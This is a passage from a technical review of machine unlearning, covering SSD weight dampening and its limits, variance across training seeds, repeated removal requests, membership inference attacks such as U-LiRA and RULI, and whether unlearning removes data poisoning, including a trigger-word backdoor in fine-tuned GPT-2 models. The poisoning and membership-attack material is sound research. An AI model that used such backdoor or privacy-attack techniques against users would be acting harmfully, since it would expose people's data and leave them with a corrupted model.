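Shrinking a weight doesn't restore the value it would have had without the sample. In the earlier example with the samples 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20, training ends at a weight of 8, and retraining without the 20 gives 5. The squared slope on the 20 is 144 and the average over all five samples is 40, a ratio of 3.6. This is above the threshold α = 3, so SSD with λ = 1 multiplies the weight by 40/144, which gives about 2.2. Setting λ to 2.25 would give exactly 5, but choosing that value requires already knowing the retrained weight.

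SSD's result also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding 100 to every sample leaves all the slopes unchanged, but SSD now takes the weight from 108 to 30, while retraining gives 105. If the 2 is removed from the original example instead, retraining gives 9.5. No SSD settings can raise the weight from 8 to 9.5, because the multiplier never exceeds 1.

Zero is a more reasonable target in a deep network. Weights usually start small, and many training runs include weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero. If a weight mattered only for the forget set, retraining with weight decay would probably leave it near zero. This argument doesn't apply to weights that also matter for retained samples. It is also weaker for a fine-tuned model, because without the withdrawn sample a weight would probably have stayed near its pre-trained value.

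### A limit on the size of the forget set

The ceiling of 1/s on the ratio F_f/F_D, where s is the forget set's share of the data, also limits how much SSD can remove at once. At α = 10 the rule selects no weights once the forget set reaches 10 per cent of the data, and it becomes stricter well before that point. If F_r is the weight's importance for the retain set, the condition F_f > αF_D is equivalent to

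F_f / F_r > α(1 − s) / (1 − αs)

as long as αs is below 1. At α = 10 this gives:

| Forget set as a share of the data | Ratio F_f/F_r that a weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 9% | 91 |
| 10% or more | No weight qualifies |

The same α is therefore much stricter for one of the 20 classes in CIFAR-20 than for one of the 100 in CIFAR-100. Lowering α to 5 moves the limit to 20 per cent of the data. Adaptive SSD avoids the limit because it always selects a set percentage of the weights, but large removals still caused damage. Schoepf and colleagues used Adaptive SSD to remove mislabelled delivery records from a network with five layers of 250 units. When the mislabelled records made up 10 per cent of the data, accuracy on new records fell from 86.6 to 82.5 per cent. They attribute such drops to the lack of a repair step.

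The limit may not hold for the original SSD code, which averages the slopes in each batch before squaring them. Suppose the forget set is 10 per cent of the data, and a weight has a slope of 1 on every forget sample and 0 on the rest. Squaring each sample's slope before averaging gives a ratio of exactly 10, so the rule doesn't select the weight. If the code averages first and each mixed batch of 100 contains ten forget samples, the average slope is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. F_f is still 1, so the ratio is 100 and the weight loses 99 per cent of its value.

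### Results from 75 training runs

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, identified this batch averaging as an error in the reference code for SSD and loss-free SSD. It biases the importance scores and makes them depend on how the program shuffles samples into batches, so the published scores were not calculated with the formula in the papers. Foster and colleagues had described SSD as deterministic and reported no variation for removing a class. But when Lanyon and colleagues reran the original code on the same trained models with different shuffles, accuracy on the other classes had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

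The experiments used 75 ResNet-18 models for each data set, each trained from scratch with a different training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Every unlearning method ran on each model with ten unlearning seeds, which fix the random choices made during unlearning. The methods had to remove five classes each from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, and five subclasses from CIFAR-20. For SSD, both the original and the corrected code used α = 10 and λ = 1.

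The table shows how much accuracy on test images varied between training seeds. Each entry is a standard deviation in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the reported average variance.

| Code | Removed class | Other classes | Removed subclass | Other images in the subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original | 0.3 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 9.6 | 17.2 | 0.8 |
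| Loss-free, original | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Loss-free, corrected | 0.0 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 0.3 |

The 21.3 corresponds to an average variance of 455, with large differences between classes. SSD would produce a variance of that size if, for example, it removed a class completely from 91 of 100 models but left the other nine with 75 per cent accuracy on it.

The error probably made the original code select more weights, which would explain why it removed the class almost every time but sometimes badly damaged the rest of the model. The corrected code selects fewer weights at the same α, so it leaves the class in some models. Lanyon and colleagues did not retune α, but they recommend doing so. Their result shows that the corrected code is unreliable at the old setting, but a better setting might reduce the variation.

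They report that the corrected code is more stable and gives results closer to retraining. Their variances show that SSD's accuracy became more stable on retained images but much less stable on removed images. They also list a run time of 373 seconds, up from 12 with the original code, probably because the program now needs a separate gradient for every sample.

Running a method repeatedly on one trained model can't make up for this variation. With I training seeds and J unlearning seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

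(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J)

where σ²_train is the variance between trained models and σ²_unlearn is the variance between runs on the same model. Increasing J reduces only the second term, which is zero for the corrected SSD. By this formula, estimating its average accuracy on a removed class to within one percentage point either way, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 1,750 trained models.

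Gradient ascent on language models has the same problem. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct five times on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and unlearned 1 per cent of the authors from each copy. Gradient ascent's scores for forgetting and general ability varied widely between copies.

### Choosing settings for a single model

A company that receives a removal request usually has one trained model, and a good average over other models doesn't show that SSD worked on the company's own. If the request covers a whole class, the company can check directly by measuring accuracy on new images of that class, which should be close to zero. It can lower α until accuracy falls that far, then test the other classes for damage.

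When the removed samples form a subclass, the right accuracy on them is unknown without a retrained model. In tests by Schoepf and colleagues, a retrained ResNet-18 put 10 per cent of the removed mushrooms in the correct broader class, 23 per cent of the lamps and 91 per cent of the sea pictures. For a vision transformer, the figures were 27, 35 and 95 per cent. A developer who sees 30 per cent after SSD can't tell whether the method has removed too much or too little. Accuracy on other images shows when α is so low that it damages the model, but not when it is too high to remove the sample's influence.

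Foster and colleagues ran an automated search of 50 trials, with α between 0.1 and 100 and λ between 0.1 and 5. They defined good unlearning as matching the retrained model's membership score, but a company without a retrained model can't apply that standard. They acknowledge that finding good settings is a practical limitation, but the values they used stayed within a fairly narrow range across two very different networks, with α from 5 to 50 and λ from 0.1 to 1. They suggest future work could estimate the settings from the losses on the forget set.

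Foster and colleagues used one α for each type of task in loss-free SSD, instead of the best value for each class, to show that the method doesn't need fine adjustment. Lanyon and colleagues found small variation when loss-free SSD removed whole classes, which supports this.

Adaptive SSD needs no search for settings, but it can remove far more than retraining would, as it did with the sea pictures. It also did so with pictures of babies in a vision transformer, leaving 41 per cent accuracy when the retrained model had 93 per cent. Schoepf and colleagues consider a universal guarantee of good settings "practically intractable" and rely instead on results across many tasks.

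### Repeated removal requests

People withdraw their data at different times, so a deployed model may need many removals. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, tested five methods that retrain or fine-tune the model, including the descent-ascent method NegGrad+, on removal requests made in sequence. Each request removed either one class or a random 1 per cent of the training images. In the random tests, accuracy on the final forget set was about 33 per cent higher than when the same methods handled only one request. NegGrad+'s performance declined the most.

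Some removed classes also came back after later removal requests, without further training on them. With SalUn, which fine-tunes selected weights on random labels, this happened to most of the classes removed between the 35th and 60th requests.

Shi and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which successive forget sets affect the same directions in weight space. Each descent-ascent step multiplies the part of the weights along a shared direction by at least 1 + ρ, for a small positive ρ. At ρ = 0.05, sixty requests would multiply it by about 19. To keep the weights from growing without limit, later updates must avoid that direction, which weakens new removals, or move back along it, which can undo old ones. Shi and colleagues prove the growth for linear models and for networks that behave almost linearly. They support the link to failed removals with a less formal argument and with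 measurements showing that updates shrank as requests accumulated.

Their results on whole classes are stronger evidence than those on random images. They treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better forgetting, but a retrained model would still classify many randomly chosen images correctly. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore have brought the models closer to a retrained model.

Shi and colleagues did not test SSD, which has a different problem with repeated requests. Its outdated F_D could do more harm than needlessly protecting weights, the effect Foster and colleagues expected. F_f comes from the current model, so if earlier edits lower the model's confidence on the remaining data, F_f can rise for weights throughout the network. In the two-label classifier, a fall in p from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the squared slopes 100 times larger. A weight that is equally important for all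 samples would then have a ratio of 100 instead of 1, and SSD would shrink it.

Recalculating F_D after each request would prevent this, but it requires the training data that SSD was supposed to let the developer discard. The developer could instead keep the original model and, at each request, apply SSD to it with all the samples withdrawn so far as one forget set. F_D would then stay valid, but the forget set would grow towards the size at which α = 10 selects no weights.

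## What membership tests show about completeness

A model that has forgotten one ordinary photograph will usually still classify it correctly, so accuracy can't show whether the photograph's influence remains. Researchers therefore use membership inference, which is informative only if it gives different results for models that trained on the sample and models that didn't. When Foster and colleagues tested SSD on individual images, the results were almost the same for both kinds of model.

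They removed 100 random images from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the percentage of those images that a simple classifier labelled as training data:

| Model | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 90.8 |
| Retrained without the images | 74.2 | 91.8 |
| After SSD | 72.7 | 85.5 |
| After training on random wrong labels | 25.2 | 10.4 |

The ResNet-18 was retrained without the 100 images, but the membership classifier still labelled 74 per cent of them as training data. The classifier had learned to detect confident predictions, and a good network is confident about most ordinary images whether or not it was trained on them.

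On the ResNet-18, the scores for SSD and the unchanged model both differed from the retrained model's score by 1.6 percentage points. On the transformer, the unchanged model was within 1.0 point of the retrained model and SSD was within 6.2. These scores would be much the same whether SSD had removed all of the images' influence or none of it.

### Errors that reveal a removal

A membership score far below the retrained model's does not show that erasure is complete. The method in the last row of the table trains the network on the removed images after giving each one a random wrong label. It would rank first if lower membership scores counted as better, but the ResNet-18's accuracy on those images dropped to 59 per cent, compared with 94 per cent after retraining.

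Foster and colleagues repeat an example from Chundawat and colleagues, in which a network recognises other aircraft but classifies one picture of a Boeing as a mushroom. A network trained without that picture would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the mistake suggests that someone had the picture removed. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made it famous. Gradient ascent is especially prone to this effect because nothing in the update stops the loss from rising too far.

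A classifier that only checks whether a sample looks like training data can't distinguish samples a model has unlearned from samples it never saw. A better test has to make that distinction.

### The membership game

Hayes and colleagues describe such a test as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set and unlearns it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a sample from the forget set. On tails, the challenger picks a sample of the same kind that was never in the training data.
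3. The attacker receives the sample and the unlearned model, and guesses which way the coin fell.

The attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and can draw more data from the same source. An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time, and no attacker could do better against exact unlearning.

Few real attackers would know this much. Hayes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that privacy is generally a worst-case property, so an evaluation should come as close as possible to the best attack. They also point out that developers of unlearning methods rarely specify which attackers they mean to stop.

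Most earlier evaluations used one decision rule for every sample. Kurmanji and colleagues, for example, took the losses on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen images, fitted a logistic regression to separate the two groups, and tested it on the other halves. Hayes and colleagues call this a population attack. Its weakness is that samples differ in how hard they are to classify, as in this invented example:

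| Photograph | Loss if never seen | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Unusual cat | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The average loss is 1.05 in both columns, so a developer who compares averages would conclude that unlearning had worked. An attacker who uses one threshold for both photographs gets at least one of the four cases wrong, but can get all four right by using a separate threshold for each photograph. Gradient ascent with a single stopping time can easily produce differences like these, which cancel out in the average.

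### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues built a separate rule for each sample by adapting LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues. Their version, U-LiRA, works as follows for one sample:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on data sets that include the sample, then unlearns it from each of them.
2. The attacker trains the same number of shadow models without the sample.
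3. For every shadow model, the attacker records the probability p that it gives to the sample's correct label and converts it to φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group of values. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation for the models that unlearned the sample, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for the models that never saw it.
5. The attacker calculates the same value, o, for the model under test and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

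P(unlearned) = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / (N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²))

Here N(o; μ, σ²) is the height at o of the normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The attacker guesses "unlearned" if the result is above one half.

The conversion in step 3 spreads out probabilities that crowd together near 1, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Suppose the converted values for a certain photograph average 4 across the unlearned models and 2 across the models that never saw it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, then o is 3.48. The curve for the unlearned models is 2.6 times as high as the other curve at that point, so P(unlearned) is 0.72. Over many models, the attacker would be right about this photograph 84 per cent of the time.

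U-LiRA also detects the Streisand effect. If unlearning pushes the loss too high, μ₁ falls below μ₀, and the attacker treats an unusually low probability as a sign of removal.

The comparison of the two curves comes from a theorem by Neyman and Pearson: for a given rate of false alarms, no test detects more true cases than one based on the ratio of the two likelihoods. The theorem applies to the true distributions of whole models, but U-LiRA replaces each model with a single number and assumes these numbers follow a normal distribution, so it isn't guaranteed to be the best attack.

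The attacker has to unlearn on the shadow models with the same method and settings the developer used on the real one. *WARP*, a 2025 paper on resisting such attacks, therefore treats U-LiRA as an adaptive attack, tailored to each unlearning method. Georgiev and colleagues' KLoM score compares the same two groups of models but measures the distance between them instead of counting correct guesses.

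### Ascent methods under U-LiRA

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. From each network they removed 40 different random sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models for each unlearning method. They used half of these models as shadow models and attacked the other half. They tuned the settings of each method.

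Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both correct more than 78 per cent of the time. After SCRUB, the teacher-and-student method, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55 per cent, close to chance. U-LiRA's advantage over chance was two to three times as large. If the population attack scored 54 per cent, U-LiRA would score between 58 and 62 per cent. SCRUB therefore hid much of the evidence that the images had been in the training data, but less than one would conclude from the population attack's accuracy alone.

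U-LiRA also outperformed the population attack by a large margin against plain ascent, NegGrad+ and every other method in the comparison, although the population attack had the advantage of a classifier trained on outputs from the model under attack. Hayes and colleagues did not test SSD.

The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this result to justify using attacks that need little compute when the aim is only to show that one method improves on another. However, the ranking doesn't measure how exposed a patient's withdrawn scan still is after unlearning.

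These networks were probably easier to attack than most. They were trained on only 25,000 images, without the usual random cropping and flipping, and reached 73 per cent accuracy on new images. Networks that generalise better are usually harder to attack.

The results also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. Every method increased the membership risk for some of the images it was meant to remove. For one image, U-LiRA gave an average probability above 0.9 that SCRUB had unlearned it, but misclassified 10 of the 100 models that had unlearned it. Those models differed only in the order in which they processed the data. A developer who audits a single model could therefore get a reassuring result by luck.

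### Stopping each sample separately

Hayes and colleagues ran a smaller test on Google's language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 they had written for later removal: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts such as a named person's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. They then removed one group at a time, using either gradient ascent or further training on the retained data.

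Neither method worked. For the invented facts and false answers, the accuracy of the U-LiRA membership attack stayed at about 80 per cent or higher. For the random strings, it fell sharply after two passes over the data, when the losses matched those of models that had never seen the strings, then climbed to 100 per cent as the losses went past that level. This final rise came from too much unlearning, so a high attack score doesn't necessarily mean that a model still remembers the sample.

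One possible remedy is to stop ascent separately for each sample. Hayes and colleagues tried this on the random strings using models that had never seen them, which a real developer would not have. At each step, they excluded any string whose log probability had fallen to the average for those models. They stopped ascent entirely once more than half of the strings had been excluded.

The U-LiRA membership test was still correct more than 75 per cent of the time. The probabilities of many strings kept falling after they had dropped out of the ascent, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string. Even if every sample has the correct target, ascent on one sample can push another past its own target.

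### A benchmark of 18 methods

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on five image datasets and two types of network. They ran 300 trials to find good settings for each method and repeated the final test on ten trained models. Each method had to remove a random 10 per cent of the training images. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in per cent. The last column shows how often a population attack correctly distinguished removed images from test images, where 50 is chance.

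| Model | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on removed images | Accuracy on test images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 98 | 56 | 73 |
| Retrained | 100 | 55 | 55 | 49 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 55 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 49 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 51 |

Gradient ascent brought the attack close to chance only by ruining the network. Across the nine combinations of data and network, it was never among the best methods for keeping accuracy close to the retrained model's or for resisting the attack. NegGrad+ was among the best in five of the nine on both measures.

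The population attack's results on CIFAR-100 show why a score near 50 is weak evidence. The attack labelled 10 per cent of the forget set as removed in all ten retrained ResNet-18 models, none of which had trained on those images. Independent coin tosses would give that result for only 0.1 per cent of the images. The attack was responding to how easy or difficult each image was.

Cadet and colleagues then ran U-LiRA against the best-performing methods, and two of them resisted it. One resets the weights with the smallest gradients and retrains the network on the retain set. The other transposes the tables of weights in the network's image filters, then retrains in the same way. On average, the first took about a fifth as long as full retraining and the second about a tenth. Approximate methods can therefore withstand a per-sample attack, but neither of these is plain gradient ascent, and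 the benchmark did not include SSD.

### Testing SSD on individual samples

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) compares SSD with other methods for removing classes, subclasses and individual samples. The paper's own method combines ideas from dampening and ascent. It uses Fisher information to find weights that matter mainly for the forget set and resets them to random values. On weights that matter for both the forget and retain sets, it applies ascent with gradient surgery.

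Vahedifar and colleagues report that their method matches or outperforms its strongest competitor. A ranking like this doesn't show how much of a sample's influence SSD leaves behind, and Foster and colleagues' test on random images can't either.

A clearer test would apply U-LiRA to images the original model has clearly memorised, with shadow models that have also gone through SSD. If the original model had barely memorised the images, the attack might show little difference whether or not SSD had worked.

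### Samples that are easiest to expose

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025) reports that randomly chosen forget sets consist mostly of samples that are hard to attack. The paper's attack, RULI, looks for vulnerable samples that the model has strongly memorised, places them in a forget set with ordinary ones, and measures leakage on the vulnerable samples alone.

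Well-tuned methods protected vulnerable samples better when the forget set contained only those samples. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that in a mixed batch, the averaged gradient doesn't change the model enough to unlearn the memorised samples. This matters because real sets of withdrawal requests will usually be mixed.

Against a method based on gradient ascent, RULI identified at least 20 per cent of the targeted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images as training data, while misidentifying 1 per cent of images that were never in training. Random guessing with the same false-positive rate would identify 1 per cent of the targeted images. At that rate, RULI also identified up to 54 per cent of targeted seven-word sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

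An attack can have low average accuracy and still identify some removed samples reliably. If removed and never-seen samples are equally common, an attacker who flags 20 per cent of the removed samples and 1 per cent of the never-seen ones has an accuracy of only 59.5 per cent, but about 95 per cent of the flagged samples are removed ones. If only 1 in 100 candidates is a removed sample, that share drops to 17 per cent, so the practical risk depends on what the attacker already knows.

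RULI also tests separately whether an attacker can tell that a sample was in the training data and whether unlearning reproduces retraining, two questions that U-LiRA combines. Suppose models retrained without a certain photograph give it an average φ of 3. Unlearning 200 other photographs might lower that value to 2 even in models that never saw this one. If models that unlearned the photograph also average 2, an attacker using this test can't tell whether it was ever in the training data. But the unlearned models still differ from the retrained ones, so unlearning hasn't reproduced retraining. Naderloui and colleagues found that most approximate methods do not come close to retraining.

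U-LiRA is still commonly used. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes it as the strongest per-sample benchmark for unlearning, although Naderloui and colleagues report that RULI exposes more than U-LiRA does.

### Exposure of the remaining samples

Removing some people's data can make other people's data easier to detect. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, U-LiRA became more successful on nearly 70 per cent of the retained images after NegGrad+, and on more than half of them after SCRUB. A likely reason is that both methods train further on the retain set, so the network fits those images more closely.

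Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, found a similar effect with a population attack. After gradient ascent, the share of retained CIFAR-10 images that the attack recognised as training data rose from 79 to 88 per cent. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection, it rose from 71 to 83 per cent. These percentages cover only retained images, so part of the increase could come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data.

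Full retraining had the same effect, raising the figure by more than 8 points on each of the three image datasets in that comparison. With fewer samples to fit, a network can fit the remaining ones more closely. This exposure therefore results partly from removing samples and would remain even if unlearning were exact.

### Comparing the model before and after

An attacker with access to both the original and the unlearned model can learn more than from either one alone. This could happen when a company updates a public model and a user has saved the earlier version or its outputs. A retained sample should get a high probability from both models, and an unseen sample a lower one from both. A removed sample should get a high probability from the original model and a lower one from the unlearned model.

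Fu and colleagues used this pattern to build an attack that sorts samples into the three groups. They trained a small network on the two models' probabilities for the correct label, or on the sum and difference of those probabilities. The attacker needs only the models' outputs and doesn't have to know which unlearning method the developer used. The table shows the percentage of samples the attack sorted correctly, where random guessing would give 33 per cent.

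| Removal method | CIFAR-100 images | Film-review sentences | News documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 80.0 | 73.7 | 64.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 74.9 | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| SCRUB | 73.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| NPO | Not tested | 70.6 | 66.0 |

The image tests used a ResNet-18. For the text tests, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small language model, to classify text, then removed 2 per cent of the samples. They combined each removal method, gradient ascent and NPO, with training on the retained text.

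In most of these tests, full retraining leaked more than the approximate methods. Fu and colleagues explain that approximate unlearning leaves some influence behind, so the probabilities of some removed samples hardly change and the attacker mistakes them for retained ones. A low score on this attack can therefore indicate incomplete removal. The attack measures what the change between versions reveals, so it can't show whether the new model has forgotten the sample.

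Comparing the original and unlearned models also exposes training samples that nobody asked to remove. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that combining both models' confidence identified these retained samples better than using either model's confidence alone.

How much leaks depends heavily on how closely the models fit their training data. On CIFAR-10, the three-way attack was right 53 per cent of the time when both models fitted the training data much better than new data, but only 38 per cent when neither did. The Pythia model was easy to attack because it overfitted, with 99 per cent accuracy on its training sentences and 46 per cent on new ones. When Fu and colleagues made the Pythia models return only a label instead of probabilities, the attack's accuracy after retraining fell from 74 to 66 per cent.

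### Why a failed attack proves little

The membership game gives a precise meaning to attack accuracy. Let d be the total variation distance between what the attacker sees on heads and what the attacker sees on tails. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible attacker wins with probability

½ + d/2

No real attack can do better than this, so an attack with accuracy a shows that d is at least 2a − 1. Apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 60 per cent means that d is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50 per cent means only that d is at least 0, which is always true. Both results are lower bounds on the difference between the two cases, but a claim of erasure needs an upper bound.

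Hayes and colleagues show that U-LiRA can miss a large difference. In an artificial case they constructed, the values for unlearned models form two separate peaks, while the values for models that never saw the sample form one peak between them. The two groups have nearly the same mean and variance, so the normal curves U-LiRA fits to them are almost identical, and its accuracy was only about 58 per cent. Replacing the normal curves with smooth curves that follow the shape of the data raised accuracy to nearly 80 per cent. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1 to 55.6 per cent.

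U-LiRA uses only the probability a model assigns to one label for one input, so better curves would not remove the problem. Two models can assign the same probability to a photograph's label and still respond differently to a cropped copy. Cadet and colleagues warn that approximate methods are only as strong as the attacks used to test them, and that some may look less effective as attacks improve.

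## Removing poisoned and mislabelled samples

Corrupted samples test unlearning more clearly than ordinary ones because researchers know their effect in advance. An attacker adds poisoned samples to give the model a specific fault, such as misclassifying any image that contains a certain mark. A model retrained without any of the poisoned samples lacks this fault, so researchers can check whether unlearning removes it from the original model.

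### Eight methods against four poisons

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods in this way. They poisoned between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the training data and gave each method the full list of poisoned samples as its forget set. They allowed each method up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training. The image networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The text models were copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

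Gradient ascent, SSD, the descent-ascent method NegGrad+ and the teacher-and-student method SCRUB all use the forget set. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested SSD only on images. The other four methods train only on the retain set. One continues training, one adds random noise to every step, and two change only the network's last few layers.

An indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on all new images, while a targeted one makes the network misclassify a single chosen image. In the text models, a backdoor produces a wrong answer whenever a review contains a trigger word. The Gaussian poison does no harm but leaves a measurable trace.

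No method removed all the effects of poisoning. With 1,250 indiscriminate poisons in the data, the original network's accuracy was 69.6 per cent. Continued training on the retain set raised it to 86.7 per cent and SCRUB raised it to 84.2 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for retraining. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced it to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing. The attack could alter the poisoned images without limit, which Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic.

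Gradient ascent had some success against targeted poisons on the image network, but accuracy on other images fell by well over 10 percentage points. It brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. The targeted attack worked on only about 30 per cent of the chosen images, so the results for this poison come from those cases.

### Measuring what remains with random noise

To make a Gaussian poison, the researchers add random noise to a training image and record the noise, using a different pattern for each image. The noise barely affects the network's accuracy, but training on the noisy image leaves a slight trace of the pattern in the weights.

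To measure the trace, they take the clean version of the image, x, and calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. If ξ is the noise and ε its standard deviation, the score is

s = (g · ξ) / (ε ‖g‖)

For a model that never trained on ξ, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever g is. Training on x + ξ lowers the loss at that point, so the loss should slope slightly downwards from x towards x + ξ. That slope shifts the score away from zero.

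In one test with 750 poisoned images, the average score was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and still 0.23 from zero after further training with noise. By chance alone, an average of 750 scores would typically be only about 0.04 from zero, so the remaining trace is clear even in a single model. The calculation takes about half a minute, whereas U-LiRA, the per-sample membership attack, needs many extra models. Because someone has to plant the noise before training, the method can evaluate an unlearning algorithm but can't check whether a patient's unaltered scan has been removed.

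The table shows results, in per cent, for 750 poisoned images. The last column is the share of poisoned images the test detects when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of fresh noise patterns. Complete removal would give 1.0.

| Model | Accuracy on test images | Poisoned images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Not listed | 2.8 |
| Retrained | 89.9 | 1.0 |
| Continued training on the retain set | 90.2 | 2.8 |
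| Continued training with noise | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |

Continued training had repaired most of the damage from the indiscriminate poison but left the Gaussian trace unchanged. Gradient ascent removed more than half of the excess over 1.0 but lowered accuracy by 28 points. NegGrad+ removed less, but Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the forget set only about a thousandth of the retain set's weight, so they tested a very mild form of ascent.

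SSD also failed. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried a range of settings, up to the point where the network's accuracy began to fall, and the test still detected a significant part of the forget set at every setting. The dampening rule makes this result unsurprising. Each image has a different noise pattern, so no small group of weights serves the poisoned images as a whole, and the trace of any single pattern probably lies in weights that many clean images also use.

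An ordinary membership test would not have revealed these failures. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a loss-based test did little better than chance even on the original network, so almost any removal method would have appeared to pass.

### Why the poison was hard to remove

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poisoned samples move the weights further than clean samples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the compute limit allows. They tested this by training a linear classifier on a network's internal features. Such a classifier has a unique best solution, so the distance between its original and retrained weights is meaningful. Removing targeted or indiscriminate poisons moved that solution much further than removing the same number of random clean images.

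Their other explanation is that training on clean samples may not move the weights in the direction needed to undo the poisoning. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, the loss on every clean sample depends only on u, and the poison has moved v from 0 to 3. The gradient on clean samples is then zero for v, so no amount of training on the retain set will return v to 0. In an artificial regression problem, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the direction from the poisoned weights to the retrained ones was nearly at right angles to the gradients on clean samples. When they removed clean samples instead, they had to remove 3,200 to shift the weights as far as 1,000 poisoned samples had.

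The argument about direction explains why training on the retain set fails, and it implies that a successful method must use the poisoned samples. Gradient ascent uses them and reduced the trace, but the earlier problems of deciding when to stop and of shared weights remain. Neither explanation covers SSD, which takes no training steps. The experiments behind both explanations used simple linear models and did not include the Gaussian poison, which probably moves the weights very little.

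### When the developer finds only some of the bad samples

Pawelczyk and colleagues assumed that the developer knows every poisoned sample. A developer who checks a random part of a large data set will find only some of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied this case in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), where the developer tries to repair the model's behaviour on all affected inputs using only the bad samples found so far.

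Researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the training images, or 500, by adding a small white patch and a false label. The trained network then gave that label to new images with the patch. They ran unlearning with between 10 and 100 per cent of the poisoned images identified, and measured how often the unlearned network gave patched images their true label.

Retraining without the poisoned images the developer had found brought no improvement until the developer had found more than 80 per cent of them. At 80 per cent, 100 poisoned images remained in the retain set, enough to cause the same fault in the new network. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning also did poorly, because both train on the contaminated retain set. SSD removed the fault when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the poisoned images, or 50.

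Although SSD succeeded, it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.5 per cent, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. No other method lowered this accuracy in the patch test.

Goel and colleagues repeated the patch test on medical images, using a network trained to detect cancer that has spread in tissue samples. SSD again worked with few identified samples. This time SCRUB also did well, because there are only two labels, so pushing the network away from the false label pushes it towards the true one. With ten labels, pushing it away from "aeroplane" could move it towards any of the other nine.

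### Why fifty images can stand for five hundred

A weight that responds only to the white patch affects the loss equally on the 500 of 50,000 images that contain the patch, and on no others, so its ratio is 100, well above the threshold α = 10. The ratio is the same whether the developer has found 50 of those images or all 500, because an average over 50 identical slopes equals an average over 500.

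The poisoned samples that nobody found protect the weight from dampening only slightly, because they make up less than 1 per cent of the data and so add little to the weight's average importance across the whole data set. Retraining on data that still contains them, however, can teach the network the patch, because a small number of examples is enough.

SSD failed completely on another kind of corruption. Goel and colleagues relabelled half of the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, and did the same with maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. Retraining gave steadily better results as the developer found more of the mislabelled images. SSD never improved on the original network, and it lowered accuracy on the other classes.

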